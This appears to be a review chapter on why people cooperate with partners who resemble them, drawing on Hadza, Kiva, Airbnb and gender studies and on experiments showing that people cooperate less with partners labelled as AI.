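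Hadza who donated similar amounts were more likely to be connected. For the choice of campmates, this held after Apicella and colleagues controlled for kinship, distance, age, sex and differences between camps. People who donated more were not named more often, so the Hadza did not simply prefer generous people.

### Choice, influence and shared surroundings

Two friends may both be generous because each sought out a generous friend. They may have become alike after they met, by imitating each other or returning favours. Or their circumstances may have made both generous. If hunters have just brought a giraffe into camp, everyone there may give honey freely, whoever their friends are.

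A one-time survey cannot distinguish these causes, because it records only who is connected to whom and what each person gave that day. Apicella and colleagues compared people within the same camp, which removes the effect of anything that affects a whole camp equally, such as the giraffe, but not of things that affect only part of it, such as a good day's foraging that two households shared. The researchers left open whether choice or influence explained their results.

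Repeated surveys can better distinguish whether people resemble their friends because of choice, influence or shared surroundings. If people choose friends like themselves, they should behave alike before they become connected. If friends influence each other, they should become more alike afterwards. If surroundings are responsible, neighbours should behave alike whether or not they are friends, and should stop doing so when they move apart. In the 1970s, researchers who followed American teenagers over time found that friends resembled each other in marijuana use and school achievement mainly because similar teenagers had become friends. Earlier researchers had attributed this resemblance to peer pressure.

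Repeated surveys of the Hadza suggested the opposite. Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, analysed honey game data from four visits between 2010 and 2016, covering 383 people in 56 camps, 137 of whom had played in at least two of the years. On every visit, generous people tended to live with other generous people, and between 24 and 39 per cent of the variation in giving was between camps. Chance produces some variation between small groups, but in every year the figure was higher than in at least 95 per cent of random reshufflings. Yet on average, only 22 per cent of a person's campmates were still living with them at the next visit.

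People can seek out generous partners only if generous people remain generous, so that others can recognise and join them. Smith found no relation between what a person gave on one visit and what they gave on the next. Among more than 21,000 pairs of people, those who had given similar amounts were no more likely to share a camp later. The research also asked 94 Hadza to rank their campmates on several traits. They disagreed about who was generous or honest, but agreed more about who worked hard or hunted well. When they ranked men as future campmates, they cared more about hunting than about character.

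The best predictor of a person's giving was how much their current campmates gave. For each extra stick that the others donated on average, the person donated about half a stick more, or 0.36 of a stick after Smith adjusted for age, marriage, camp size and other characteristics. Influence among campmates would produce this pattern, but so would shared surroundings. In 2013, some participants could also gamble honey on an even chance of doubling it. Campmates were similar in how much they gambled as well as in how much they gave, which suggests that recent good or bad fortune may have affected both. Giving still clustered by camp after Smith adjusted for gambling, though by a narrow margin.

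The follow-up counts strongly against the idea that the Hadza sort themselves into lasting groups of generous and selfish people, but it does not rule out choices made over shorter periods. The visits were one to three years apart, while camps moved every few weeks. If people left camps where others were giving little at the time, the researchers could have missed it.

The Hadza results also match only part of the evolutionary models described earlier, in which cooperation spreads if cooperators meet each other often enough. Cooperators in this forager society did cluster in that way, but in the honey game the Hadza showed no sign of the fixed, inherited tendency to cooperate or not that many of the models assume.

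In other small societies, people also choose partners for reasons besides generosity. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2018), in *A friend in need is a friend indeed*, found in an experiment that Agta hunter-gatherers gave resources to those in need rather than to fellow cooperators. Von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues (2019), in *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, tracked men's cooperation partners for eight years. Men mostly named kin, men who had named them, and the partners of their partners. High-status men also gained more partners, as expected if everyone preferred them, but men who cooperated with others of higher status then rose in status themselves. A single survey would have found high-status men working together, but could not have shown that both processes contributed.

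### Lending to people who resemble the lender

Kiva, a website founded in 2005, lets anyone make an interest-free loan of $25 or more to an entrepreneur in a developing country. Lenders choose from requests posted online, so where they live and work limits their choice much less than it limits their choice of friends. In *Microfinance decision making*, Galak, Small and Stephen (2011) found that lenders favoured borrowers who shared their gender, their occupation or the first letter of their name. An initial gives no information about whether someone will repay, so the preference for a shared initial resembles the coin-toss experiments, in which people gave more to strangers whose coin had landed the same way as theirs.

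By August 2011, 81 per cent of the money lent through Kiva had gone to women, so women's loans to women show a preference for their own gender only if women chose female borrowers more often than men did.

Liking is only one possible reason for lenders to favour borrowers similar to themselves. They may also expect these borrowers to repay. *Sex and credit* (2017), a study of loan officers and their clients, points out that lenders may find similar borrowers easier and cheaper to monitor, so favouring them could be efficient.

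Researchers can separate these motives by asking lenders how risky and how needy each borrower seems, as they did in a microfinance experiment described by the Russell Sage Foundation. Lenders preferred borrowers who shared their gender and ethnicity even after the researchers accounted for perceived risk and need, which suggests a preference for similar people beyond any belief about repayment. In further versions of the experiment with three other sets of participants, however, the preference appeared only in some subgroups.

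### Similarity and reputation on Airbnb

A stranger's reputation is better evidence of how they will behave than their age or home state. So if people trust similar partners because they take similarity as a sign of trustworthiness, similarity should matter less when a partner has a good reputation. In *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users* (2017), Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues tested this with 8,906 American users of Airbnb, a website where people rent out their homes to travellers.

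Each participant received 100 credits and saw the profiles of five supposed fellow users. They could keep the credits or invest any number of them in each person. The experimenters tripled what the participant invested, and the receiver could then return some of it or keep everything, much as in the trust game. More credits meant a better chance of winning one of 100 prizes of $100. The experimenters had invented the receivers and built their profiles to match the participant on all, three, two or none of four characteristics (age group, gender, marital status and home state).

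Four of the five profiles had similar ratings and numbers of reviews. The fifth, which did not match the participant on any characteristic, had either a better or a worse reputation than the others.

Among profiles with similar reputations, participants invested less in people who were less like them. But they invested about 15 credits more in a completely dissimilar person with the best reputation than in someone who matched them on everything but had an ordinary reputation. A completely dissimilar person with the worst reputation received about 6 credits less than one with an ordinary reputation. A good reputation raised investment by 4 to 8 credits less among participants who disliked risk, as measured by how large a prize they wanted before they would buy a lottery ticket.

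The experimenters improved only the most dissimilar person's reputation, so they did not test how a similar person with the same excellent reputation would have fared. Participants may still have preferred similar people but cared more about reviews than similarity. The results for the other profiles suggest this, because participants still favoured the more similar people among those with ordinary reputations.

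Regardless of similarity, participants also invested up to 3.4 credits more in women than in men, and up to 2.5 more in married people than in single ones. For men and single people, these general preferences worked against the preference for similar partners. When Abrahao and colleagues left the general preferences out of their calculations, the effect of similarity disappeared for both groups.

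The experiment probably understates the effect of similarity on the real site, because its profiles had no photographs and gave no hint of race, nationality, religion or class. Hiding such details is not an easy remedy for discrimination, since people are also wary of strangers they know little about. *The Cost of Anonymity in the Sharing Economy* reports that consumers distrust and avoid sellers who have no profile photo. Reviews are not a neutral substitute either. *Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* points out that users write them about each other, so ratings can pass users' biases on to the next customer.

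Abrahao and colleagues, one of whom worked for Airbnb, also examined a million real requests to stay. Hosts with more reviews and better ratings received requests from guests who differed from them more in age and gender. Those guests were choosing whose home to sleep in, a more serious decision than investing free credits. But the researchers could not see which other hosts each guest had considered, so a 25-year-old who asked to stay with a well-reviewed host of 60 may have cared more about reviews than age, or may have found only one available room in the area.

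## Shared gender between human partners

The Airbnb participants preferred people who resembled them, including in gender, but they also preferred women, whatever their own gender. Most research on gender and cooperation tests whether men or women cooperate more, without comparing all four pairings of men and women.

### Men and women overall

Balliet, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Sex differences in cooperation*, pooled 272 effect sizes from 50 years of social dilemma experiments. Overall, men and women cooperated about equally. Women were 0.05 standard deviations more cooperative, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

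Differences appeared once the researchers took the partner's gender into account. Men playing with men cooperated more than women playing with women (d = 0.16, about 54 per cent against 46). In mixed pairs, women cooperated more than men (d = 0.22). Men also cooperated more than women when the same players met repeatedly. Women cooperated more in larger groups and in more recent studies, but these two differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other features of the experiments.

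The first of these figures compares men paired with men to women paired with women, so it does not show whether men cooperate more with men than with women. The method used earlier for nurses and teachers can separate the effect of the participant's gender from that of the partner's, each counted as men minus women. The gap of 0.16 between men facing men and women facing women is the participant effect plus the partner effect. The gap of −0.22 between men facing women and women facing men is the participant effect minus the partner effect, because the partners are reversed. Solving the two equations gives a participant effect of −0.03 and a partner effect of 0.19, which would mean that people cooperate slightly more with men.

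The similarity effect cancels out of both equations, because one compares two same-gender pairings and the other compares two mixed-gender ones. Neither gap would change if people strongly favoured or avoided their own gender.

The partner effect of 0.19 is not reliable either. The two gaps come from different sets of experiments, and in much of this research the players did not know their partner's gender, so they could not respond to it, at least on the first move. In a repeated game, they could respond to how men tend to play without knowing that they were playing with men.

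Repeating the game seems to matter a great deal. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma hundreds of times and found that men paired with men cooperated almost twice as often as women paired with women. In *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018) ran a computerised version in the United Kingdom with more than 300 rounds and again found a substantial difference, which they call puzzling. In PsyPost's *Men and women cooperate equally for the common good*, Balliet explains that men cooperate with one another because men who formed coalitions to hunt and fight gained food and property during human evolution.

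Later cross-cultural research gives little support to a general difference of this kind. Spadaro, Jin and Balliet found no consistent gender difference in cooperation in experiments with adults in 20 industrialised societies. Fox, Scelza and colleagues (2023), in *New perspectives on the evolution of women's cooperation*, report this result and a study of children in 21 societies that found no gender difference in generosity or fairness. They argue that researchers have put too much weight on male coalitions, partly because most of the experiments took place in Western, industrialised countries. Even in those countries, the results for same-gender groups conflict. *Sex differences in cooperativeness*, which reports an experiment with Buryats in southern Siberia, counts four earlier studies in which women cooperated more in same-gender groups, one in which men did and five with no significant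 difference.

One large experiment did find that women cooperated less than men. In *A cross-national analysis of sex differences in prisoner's dilemma games* (Dorrough and Glöckner, 2019), 2,429 people in 12 countries played a single round of the game for real money, with samples representative of each country's adults in age and gender. The women cooperated less because they expected less cooperation from their anonymous partners.

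### Greed and fear

Men and women might cooperate equally often in a Prisoner's Dilemma but defect for different reasons. Brent Simpson proposed in *Sex, Fear, and Greed* (2003) that men respond more strongly to greed, the motive for exploiting a partner, and women to fear, or distrust. In standard payoff notation, greed is T − R and fear is P − S. Since the Prisoner's Dilemma contains both, the two tendencies could cancel out.

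Experimenters tested the idea by changing the payoffs so that only one motive remained. The table gives the participant's points and the shares of women and men who cooperated. Simpson ran the Greed Dilemma twice.

| Game | Both cooperate | Participant defects alone | Both defect | Participant cooperates alone | Women cooperating | Men cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, for comparison | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
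| Greed Dilemma | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 47% and 57% | 22% and 33% |
| Fear-of-Greed Dilemma | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 26% | 43% |

In the Greed Dilemma, a player whose partner defects gets 1 point whether or not they defect too, so players have no reason to defect out of fear. The only reason to defect is to get 4 points instead of 2 when the partner cooperates, and men defected much more often than women.

Simpson's test of fear failed at first. In *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* (2005), Ko Kuwabara objected that Simpson's Fear Dilemma removed both players' temptation to exploit each other, so neither had much reason to expect the other to do it. Kuwabara designed the Fear-of-Greed Dilemma, in which only the partner is tempted. Against a cooperator, the participant gets 4 points whether they cooperate or defect. Against a defector, they get 1 point for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Women cooperated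 less than men in this game, and their expectations about the partner helped to explain the difference.

The trust game also separates the motives, with fear affecting the first role and greed the second. Simpson and Van Vugt's review *Sex Differences in Cooperation*, which shares its title with the 2011 meta-analysis, reports that women in the first role usually entrust less money, while men in the second role return less. Men returned less in the United States, Japan, China and South Korea. Similarly, in a summary published by LSE of 96 Prisoner's Dilemmas with more than 3,500 people in six countries, women cooperated more than men when the game carried little risk and less when it carried a lot.

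Simpson and Van Vugt attribute the difference to evolution. They argue that women gained more from caution because they invest more in each child, while men gained more from taking risks because they competed for mates. They acknowledge leaving out social and cultural causes. The games can't show whether women's caution evolved or was learnt from dealing with men.

Another problem for the hypothesis is its prediction that men and women should cooperate equally in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma because greed and fear balance there. The pooled results fit that prediction, but the results from the 12 countries do not. Women there cooperated less than men, although for the reason the hypothesis predicts. The balance between greed and fear should in any case depend on the payoffs, and men should cooperate less than women when T − R is large and P − S is small.

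Simpson's and Kuwabara's participants did not know their partner's gender, so these are effects of the participant's own gender. They matter for shared gender because both men and women who believe that men are greedy have a reason to distrust men.

### When players know each other's gender

People do expect women to cooperate more than men. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, raters expected 64 per cent of women and 44 per cent of men to cooperate in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and male and female raters did not differ in their overall expectations. The evidence for a real difference in kindness is much weaker. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, collected 15,016 decisions from dictator games and found that women gave away 4 percentage points more of the money than men did. A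 share of money is not the same measure as a share of people who cooperate, but the 20-point gap that raters expected looks exaggerated.

If players act on the belief, everyone should cooperate more with women. Carter and colleagues reported that pattern in 2007 in a small journal of undergraduate research, and *Social overshadowing* reports the same partner effect. Bazazi and colleagues cite Carter's experiment as a forerunner of their own, which assigned genders to both human and AI partners.

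Other experiments with known partners fit this pattern less well. Cigarini, Vicens and Perelló (2020), in *Gender-based pairings influence cooperative expectations and behaviours*, ran a Prisoner's Dilemma at a street arts festival. In one version, 290 people looked into a randomly chosen partner's eyes for 30 seconds, predicted what the partner would do and then made their own choice. Drouvelis, Gerson and colleagues (2023), in *Large losses from little lies*, had about 960 people in Britain, Singapore and online play a game from a television show. Two players chatted by text for two minutes, and each then chose whether to split or steal £20. If both split, they got £10 each. If only one stole, that player got the full £20, and if both stole, neither got anything.

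| Participant and partner | Cooperated after eye contact, Cigarini and colleagues | Chose to split, Drouvelis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Man with man | 76% | Reference |
| Man with woman | 92% | 1 point less often |
| Woman with man | 84% | 11 points more often |
| Woman with woman | 83% | 8 points more often |

At the festival, cooperation averaged 8.5 points lower in matched pairings than in mixed ones, so the similarity effect was negative. Nearly all of it came from men, who cooperated less with other men than with women. However, only 50 participants were men paired with men, and based on the published standard errors, the margin of error on the similarity effect is about nine points either way. The researchers also did not know what relationships participants had with one another, and people often go to festivals with partners and friends.

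In the second experiment, the similarity effect was also negative, at about 1 point, and far too small to distinguish from zero. Women clearly stole less often than men, by about 10 points. The greed hypothesis predicts this, because a player whose partner steals gets nothing either way, which gives the split-or-steal game the same structure as the Greed Dilemma. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, personality and other characteristics and pools all versions of the game. In some versions, players did not know their partner's gender or had reason to doubt it, which would dilute any effect of sharing it. But telling players the truth about their partner's gender changed the rate of stealing by only 1 point.

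Drouvelis and colleagues also let some players lie about their gender. Of the 166 people who could do so, 45 lied, and they were about 32 percentage points more likely to steal than people who played without any information on gender. After the same adjustments, stealing was 11 to 12 points more common in the version that allowed lying than in the versions that did not, although the unadjusted difference was not statistically significant. The liars who stole most often were men who posed as women to a female partner and women who posed as men to a female partner. The men were falsely claiming to share their partner's gender, while the women were hiding that they did. The women would have had no reason to lie if appearing to share the partner's gender were the best way to win trust. With so few liars in each group, this is only suggestive.

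How men treat women may have more to do with how they want to be seen than with trust. Simpson and Van Vugt describe an experiment by Norbert Kerr and Robert MacCoun in which two people squeezed rubber bulbs to earn a shared bonus, and one person's effort was enough for both. Both men and women were more likely to leave the work to a man than to a woman. In public goods games by Jane Sell and colleagues, men who believed they were playing with women contributed more than any other participants when contributions were visible. When contributions were hidden, neither the players' gender nor the group's gender mix made a difference. Simpson and Van Vugt think the men were advertising their generosity to possible mates. Sell argues that men expect women to follow their lead, so they expect to gain by starting generously. Under both explanations, men cooperate more because their partners are women,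 which is the opposite of favouring one's own gender.

Other people's gender can matter even when they are only watching. In *Gender differences in cooperation with group membership* (Charness and Rustichini, 2011), each session had two single-gender groups in separate rooms. Each person played a Prisoner's Dilemma once in front of their own group and once in front of the other. Men cooperated substantially less often when their own group was watching, and women substantially more often. Drouvelis and colleagues interpret this as men wanting to look tough to other men and women wanting to look kind to other women. A theory based on reputation can fit this result only if men and women benefit from different reputations.

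### Bargaining in threes

In a two-player game, participants can treat their partner worse but cannot choose a different one. In *An Experiment on Gender Representation in Majoritarian Bargaining* (Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues, 2023), groups of three divided a sum of money by majority vote, so two members could share it and leave the third with nothing. The experimenters varied the number of women in each group.

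Women earned less than men. They received much the same shares when they were part of an alliance, but they were left out more often. Exclusion alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that in a group of two men and one woman, two people always split the money equally. If the men pair up half the time and each pairs with the woman a quarter of the time, the woman is in half of the deals and earns 25 per cent of the money on average, while each man is in three quarters of them and earns 37.5 per cent.

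A preference for one's own gender would explain this gap if it appeared only in groups with a male majority. In a group of two women and one man, the same preference would leave the man out and reverse the gap. Baranski and colleagues ran the experiment with two pools of participants. With a female majority, the gap almost disappeared in one pool and hardly changed in the other, but it did not reverse in either. A preference for one's own gender combined with an equally strong preference for allying with men would produce the first result. A preference for allying with men by itself would produce the second.

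That reading is too simple because it treats every exclusion as a choice made by the other two. Baranski and colleagues found that outright discrimination could cause the gap, but so could differences in how men and women bargain. A person who holds out for more or is slower to propose a deal may be left out for reasons unrelated to the others' preferences. In the 2022 version of their paper, they also found that all-female groups were the most likely to give everyone a share and to agree unanimously, and all-male groups the least likely.

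### A group or a stereotype

Men are an exception to the pattern in nearly all the groups discussed so far, where people expected more cooperation from their own side. At the festival, 72 per cent of men paired with a man expected him to cooperate, compared with 92 per cent of women paired with a man.

A simple stereotype does not explain those figures either. If everyone believed that men are selfish, women would have been as wary of men as other men were. They were less wary, and they were right, since 92 per cent of the men paired with women cooperated. People seem to expect a man to treat a woman differently from how he treats another man. These expectations resemble social roles more than loyalty within a group.

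Even a clear stereotype does not always affect behaviour. *The Case of Gender* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) found that both men and women expected women in general to cooperate more. But participants did not use gender when they predicted what particular people would do or chose whether to play with them. Men and women cooperated equally often. Orbell and colleagues suggest that people base their general expectations on the different roles men and women have outside the laboratory, and that those roles seemed irrelevant inside it. This could explain why the preference for female partners appears in some experiments and not in others.

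The best evidence that shared gender can work as a group identity comes from northern Liberia. *Why do women co-operate more in women's groups?* reports a public goods game in 83 communities, in which people contributed to a small local development project. Women contributed substantially more when they played only with women than in mixed groups, where they gave about as much as men. Neither the value of the project, fear of being found out, nor a wish to match what others gave explained the difference. The paper suggests that women in all-female groups may have seen themselves as representing the women of the community and wanted to show public spirit. That would fit social identity theory, with the setting bringing out a group identity. But comparing all-female groups with mixed ones cannot rule out an effect of the partners' gender alone, because men might also have given more if everyone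 else in their group had been a woman.

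## How people cooperate with a partner labelled as a machine

People often cooperate less with a partner once they know it is a machine. Researchers call this drop the machine penalty. The term covers only the effect of knowing what the partner is, not any reluctance caused by how the machine plays.

People may treat machines as outsiders by default, with humanity as the in-group. If so, the theories of favouritism should apply to machines too. Under bounded generalized reciprocity, for example, people would expect little from a machine because it takes no part in their exchange of favours, and they would defect mainly out of distrust. Alternatively, people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return, which Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* as reciprocity with unequal obligations. People would then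 defect mainly to exploit the machine.

Researchers cannot tell these accounts apart with the method used for nurses and teachers, because every participant in these experiments is human. If participants all cooperate less with machines, they may be favouring their own kind, or machines may be a type of partner that nobody treats generously. Researchers need other evidence, such as what people expect from a machine, how they feel after exploiting one and whether they care who receives its earnings.

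### Early experiments

In an early experiment that the psychologist Sara Kiesler and her colleagues published in 1996, participants discussed a Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a computer partner. They broke promises to the computer more readily than promises to the person.

*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes studies that compared people's brain activity when they played against humans and machines. In rock-paper-scissors, a region associated with inferring other people's beliefs and intentions was active against a human, but not against a machine that followed a known program. Experimenters found a similar pattern in the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A region associated with negative emotion also responded less to unfair offers from a machine than to those from a human.

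A machine may also play differently from a person, so comparing cooperation with the two does not isolate the effect of the label. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. They recruited 698 people online to play a Prisoner's Dilemma of at least 50 rounds with the same partner. Half played with another person and half with a learning program called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional defection and punishes prolonged defection. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite, so they misled about half of the participants overall.

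Participants cooperated 46 per cent of the time with the program and 41 per cent with people, because cooperation between people declined over the game while the program kept it steady. Those who thought their partner was a program cooperated less throughout, whether or not they were right. A program that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than a real human did. Telling participants that their partner was a program reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel this advantage.

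The label made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round, but it did in the second and third, regardless of what the partner had done before. This is slight evidence against distrust as the explanation, because people who distrusted programs from the outset should have defected in the first round. However, the first-round estimate was too imprecise to rule distrust out.

In later rounds, the gap was no longer purely a response to the label. S++ keeps its strategy as long as its earnings reach a target, and it lowers the target when they fall short. A lower target makes the program less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Participants who knew they were playing with a program defected more, which lowered its target further, so their initial prejudice could make the program less cooperative.

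Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 people, truthfully, that their partner was a program and that people tend to do better if they treat it like a human. The advice made essentially no difference.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, also changed only the partner's label. Thirty people each played 50 rounds with a partner labelled as a human, 50 with one labelled as a rule-based program and 50 with one labelled as a large language model. The same language model played all three partners, but the label significantly affected most measures of cooperation. With only 30 people, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

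### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

To find out why people cooperate less with machines, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, asked participants to make a choice and predict their partner's. They recruited Americans online for nine experiments, most of them single games. They told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as humans do, and it cooperated as often as earlier human players had.

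The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and trust game whose payoffs appeared earlier. In another game, Chicken, each player got 70 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got 20. In the stag hunt, each player got 100 points if both cooperated, 50 for defecting whatever the other did, and nothing for cooperating alone.

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
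|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human but cooperated less with it. The clearest case is the trust game, where three quarters of second players shared the gains with a human and only a third shared them with the AI. Distrust cannot explain this, because second players choose after the first player has already trusted them. First players, who could not take advantage of anyone, trusted the AI about as often as a human (78 and 74 per cent).

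In Chicken, a player who expects the partner to defect does better by cooperating, earning 20 points instead of nothing. If distrust of the AI explained the results, participants would have cooperated with it more, but they cooperated less. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Participants mostly cooperated with the AI in that game, so a wish to beat machines does not explain the results either.

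The results on people's expectations in the Prisoner's Dilemma are less conclusive. Only about 100 people played with each kind of partner, so the 7-point difference in expectations has a margin of error of about 14 points either way and does not rule out moderate distrust of the AI. But among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with the AI. This comparison is the measure of exploitation recommended earlier.

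Karpus and colleagues then tested kindness more directly with a game in three steps. The first player decides whether to continue the game. The second player, who has nothing to gain by it, then decides whether to let the first player choose the outcome. Finally, the first player chooses between $1 for each player and $2 for themselves. At this last step, 43 per cent of first players shared with a human and 22 per cent with an AI. Those who took everything from the AI felt less guilty than those who took everything from a human.

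Advantageous inequity aversion can explain this pattern. If exploiting a cooperator causes no discomfort when the partner is a machine, a player who would settle for 70 points with a human takes the 100. Karpus and colleagues suggest another reason. When two people cooperate, each gives something up for the other, but people may think that a machine only does what it was designed to do and so makes no sacrifice for them to return.

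### Guilt in Japan and the United States

Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games in 2021 with 600 people in Japan and published the comparison in 2025. Participants read translations of the original instructions and played for similar stakes.

| Cooperation rate | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | United States, human partner | United States, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
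| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

After each game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative human averaged 1.5 for guilt, compared with 0.7 for those who had exploited an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt similarly guilty after exploiting a human. After exploiting an AI, they also reported more anger and disappointment and less happiness than the Americans did.

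The measured difference in guilt between Americans who exploited a human and those who exploited an AI is probably an underestimate. Only a quarter of second players in the trust game exploited a human, and they were presumably the people who minded least. Two thirds exploited the AI, including many who would have felt too guilty to do the same to a person, yet their average guilt was still lower.

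The results do not rule out a machine penalty in Japan. Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69 per cent cooperated with a human and 61 per cent with an AI, but an experiment of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap that small. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference was not statistically significant.

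Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt restrains people in Japan, and cite research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to think that robots can have emotions. The link between guilt and cooperation in their own data is only a correlation. A norm of treating machines fairly could explain both, if people feel guilty when they break it. The two samples also came from different online labour markets.

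### Who receives the machine's earnings

Taking 100 points instead of 70 from a human partner costs that person money, but nobody loses anything if the partner is a program whose points are worth nothing. A participant who is careful not to hurt other people has no reason to cooperate with the program, so some of the machine penalty may reflect an accurate understanding of the experiment.

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of earlier experiments and found drastic differences in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. They then compared the arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants cared substantially more about the machine's payoff, and returned its favours more, when they knew that a human would receive the money than when they knew that no such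 person existed. When the experimenters said nothing about the earnings, participants showed little concern. From survey answers, von Schenk and colleagues concluded that people form convenient beliefs about where the money goes. Someone who wants to keep everything can decide that nobody will miss it.

This supports the view that people owe a machine less because usually no person benefits from what it receives. A purely group-based account does not predict that cooperation improves when a person receives the machine's points, since the partner is still a machine. But participants may have been helping that person as a fellow human, through the machine.

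Karpus and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments to their American games, in which they told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. Those participants still exploited the AI in the trust game. People may not feel the same concern for an institution as for a particular person.

### Bargaining with players labelled as AI

A three-player bargaining game offers more ways to disadvantage someone than a two-player game. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, adapted the game in which Baranski and colleagues had found that women earned less than men. Three players had two minutes to divide 12 points. To reach an agreement, at least two of them had to hold the same division for ten seconds, and anyone outside the agreement got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and lost value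 every second, falling to nothing at the end. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants were human, so the experiment measures reactions to the label rather than to an AI's behaviour. Participants didn't know their own label, so those labelled as AI had no reason to bargain differently from the rest, except in response to how others treated them.

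In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of 72.5 pence per round and those labelled as human earned 87.9 pence, a gap of about 18 per cent (d = 0.44). Players labelled as AI were in the final agreement slightly less often, in 83.5 per cent of rounds compared with 88.2 per cent. Most of the gap arose because they received less when they were part of an agreement, 87 pence on average compared with almost £1 for players labelled as human. By contrast, the gender gap in the earlier bargaining experiments arose mainly because others left women out of agreements.

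Even when all three players agreed, those labelled as AI earned about 12 pence less than those labelled as human. The gap was 22 pence when two of the three players were labelled as human and 12 pence when only one was. It did not change noticeably over ten rounds with the same partners.

The bias was already present in the opening proposals. Players with one opponent of each kind offered about 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to 2.6 to the AI-labelled one, whether others saw them as human or AI. Participants may have thought an AI deserved less, or that it would accept less.

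Groups in which all three players were labelled as AI earned 76.8 pence per player per round, only 5 per cent less than the 80.5 pence in groups labelled as entirely human. So in mixed groups, the label mainly shifted money from one kind of player to the other and did little to prevent agreement.

Players leaned towards partners labelled as human. No one knew their own label, so similarity cannot have guided them, but the pattern of deals could be mistaken for homophily. When their two opponents carried different labels, players labelled as human made 62.9 per cent of their two-player deals with the other human-labelled player, while players labelled as AI made 52.8 per cent of theirs with the human-labelled opponent. In a group with two human-labelled players, each preferred the other, so they easily came together. In a group with only one, both AI-labelled players preferred that player,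 who saw two AIs and had no reason to prefer either.

### Acting on behalf of a human

Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that their group might include independent AI agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. They expected the penalty to be smaller when the AI represented a person. Earlier work gave them reason to expect this, including *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026). In that study, people bargained with an agent based on a GPT language model, and in one condition another participant could benefit from the agent's earnings.

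Players labelled as human earned 16.0 pence per round more than those labelled as AI when the AI was independent and 14.8 pence more when it acted for someone, so delegation did not clearly reduce the gap. The margin of error is wide enough that delegation could have reduced the gap by about half or increased it by almost as much. Still, the result counts against the idea that people treat a machine as they would a human when it acts for a person.

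This seems to conflict with the results of von Schenk and colleagues, but they changed who received the money, while Godazgar and colleagues changed who made the decisions. Participants facing an independent AI may already have assumed that someone would profit from it. Bargaining also makes players compete for the same 12 points, which gives them a reason to resist generous feelings towards anyone.

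About 9 per cent of participants doubted that the supposed AI players were really AI, which would tend to shrink the gap. Nearly a third of those who joined a group left or failed a check before the analysis. Godazgar and colleagues could not tell whether people left at different rates depending on the labels.

### When nobody can see what the machine did

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no penalty for the AI label in a public goods game. Each group consisted of three people and a program labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens to keep or put in a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every player. Players saw only the group's total contribution.

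The 236 participants began by giving 40 to 50 tokens and ended by giving 30 to 40. On average, those who believed that one member was an AI gave 0.4 tokens less than the others. An equivalence test ruled out any effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. This is stronger evidence than simply failing to find a difference, which can happen because a sample is small. But the test treated participants as independent, even though group members respond to one another's contributions. The true margin is therefore probably somewhat wider.

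Participants also cooperated about equally often in a later Prisoner's Dilemma, and had similar views about how much people ought to contribute, whichever label they had seen. Nearly one in five doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not reveal a significant effect.

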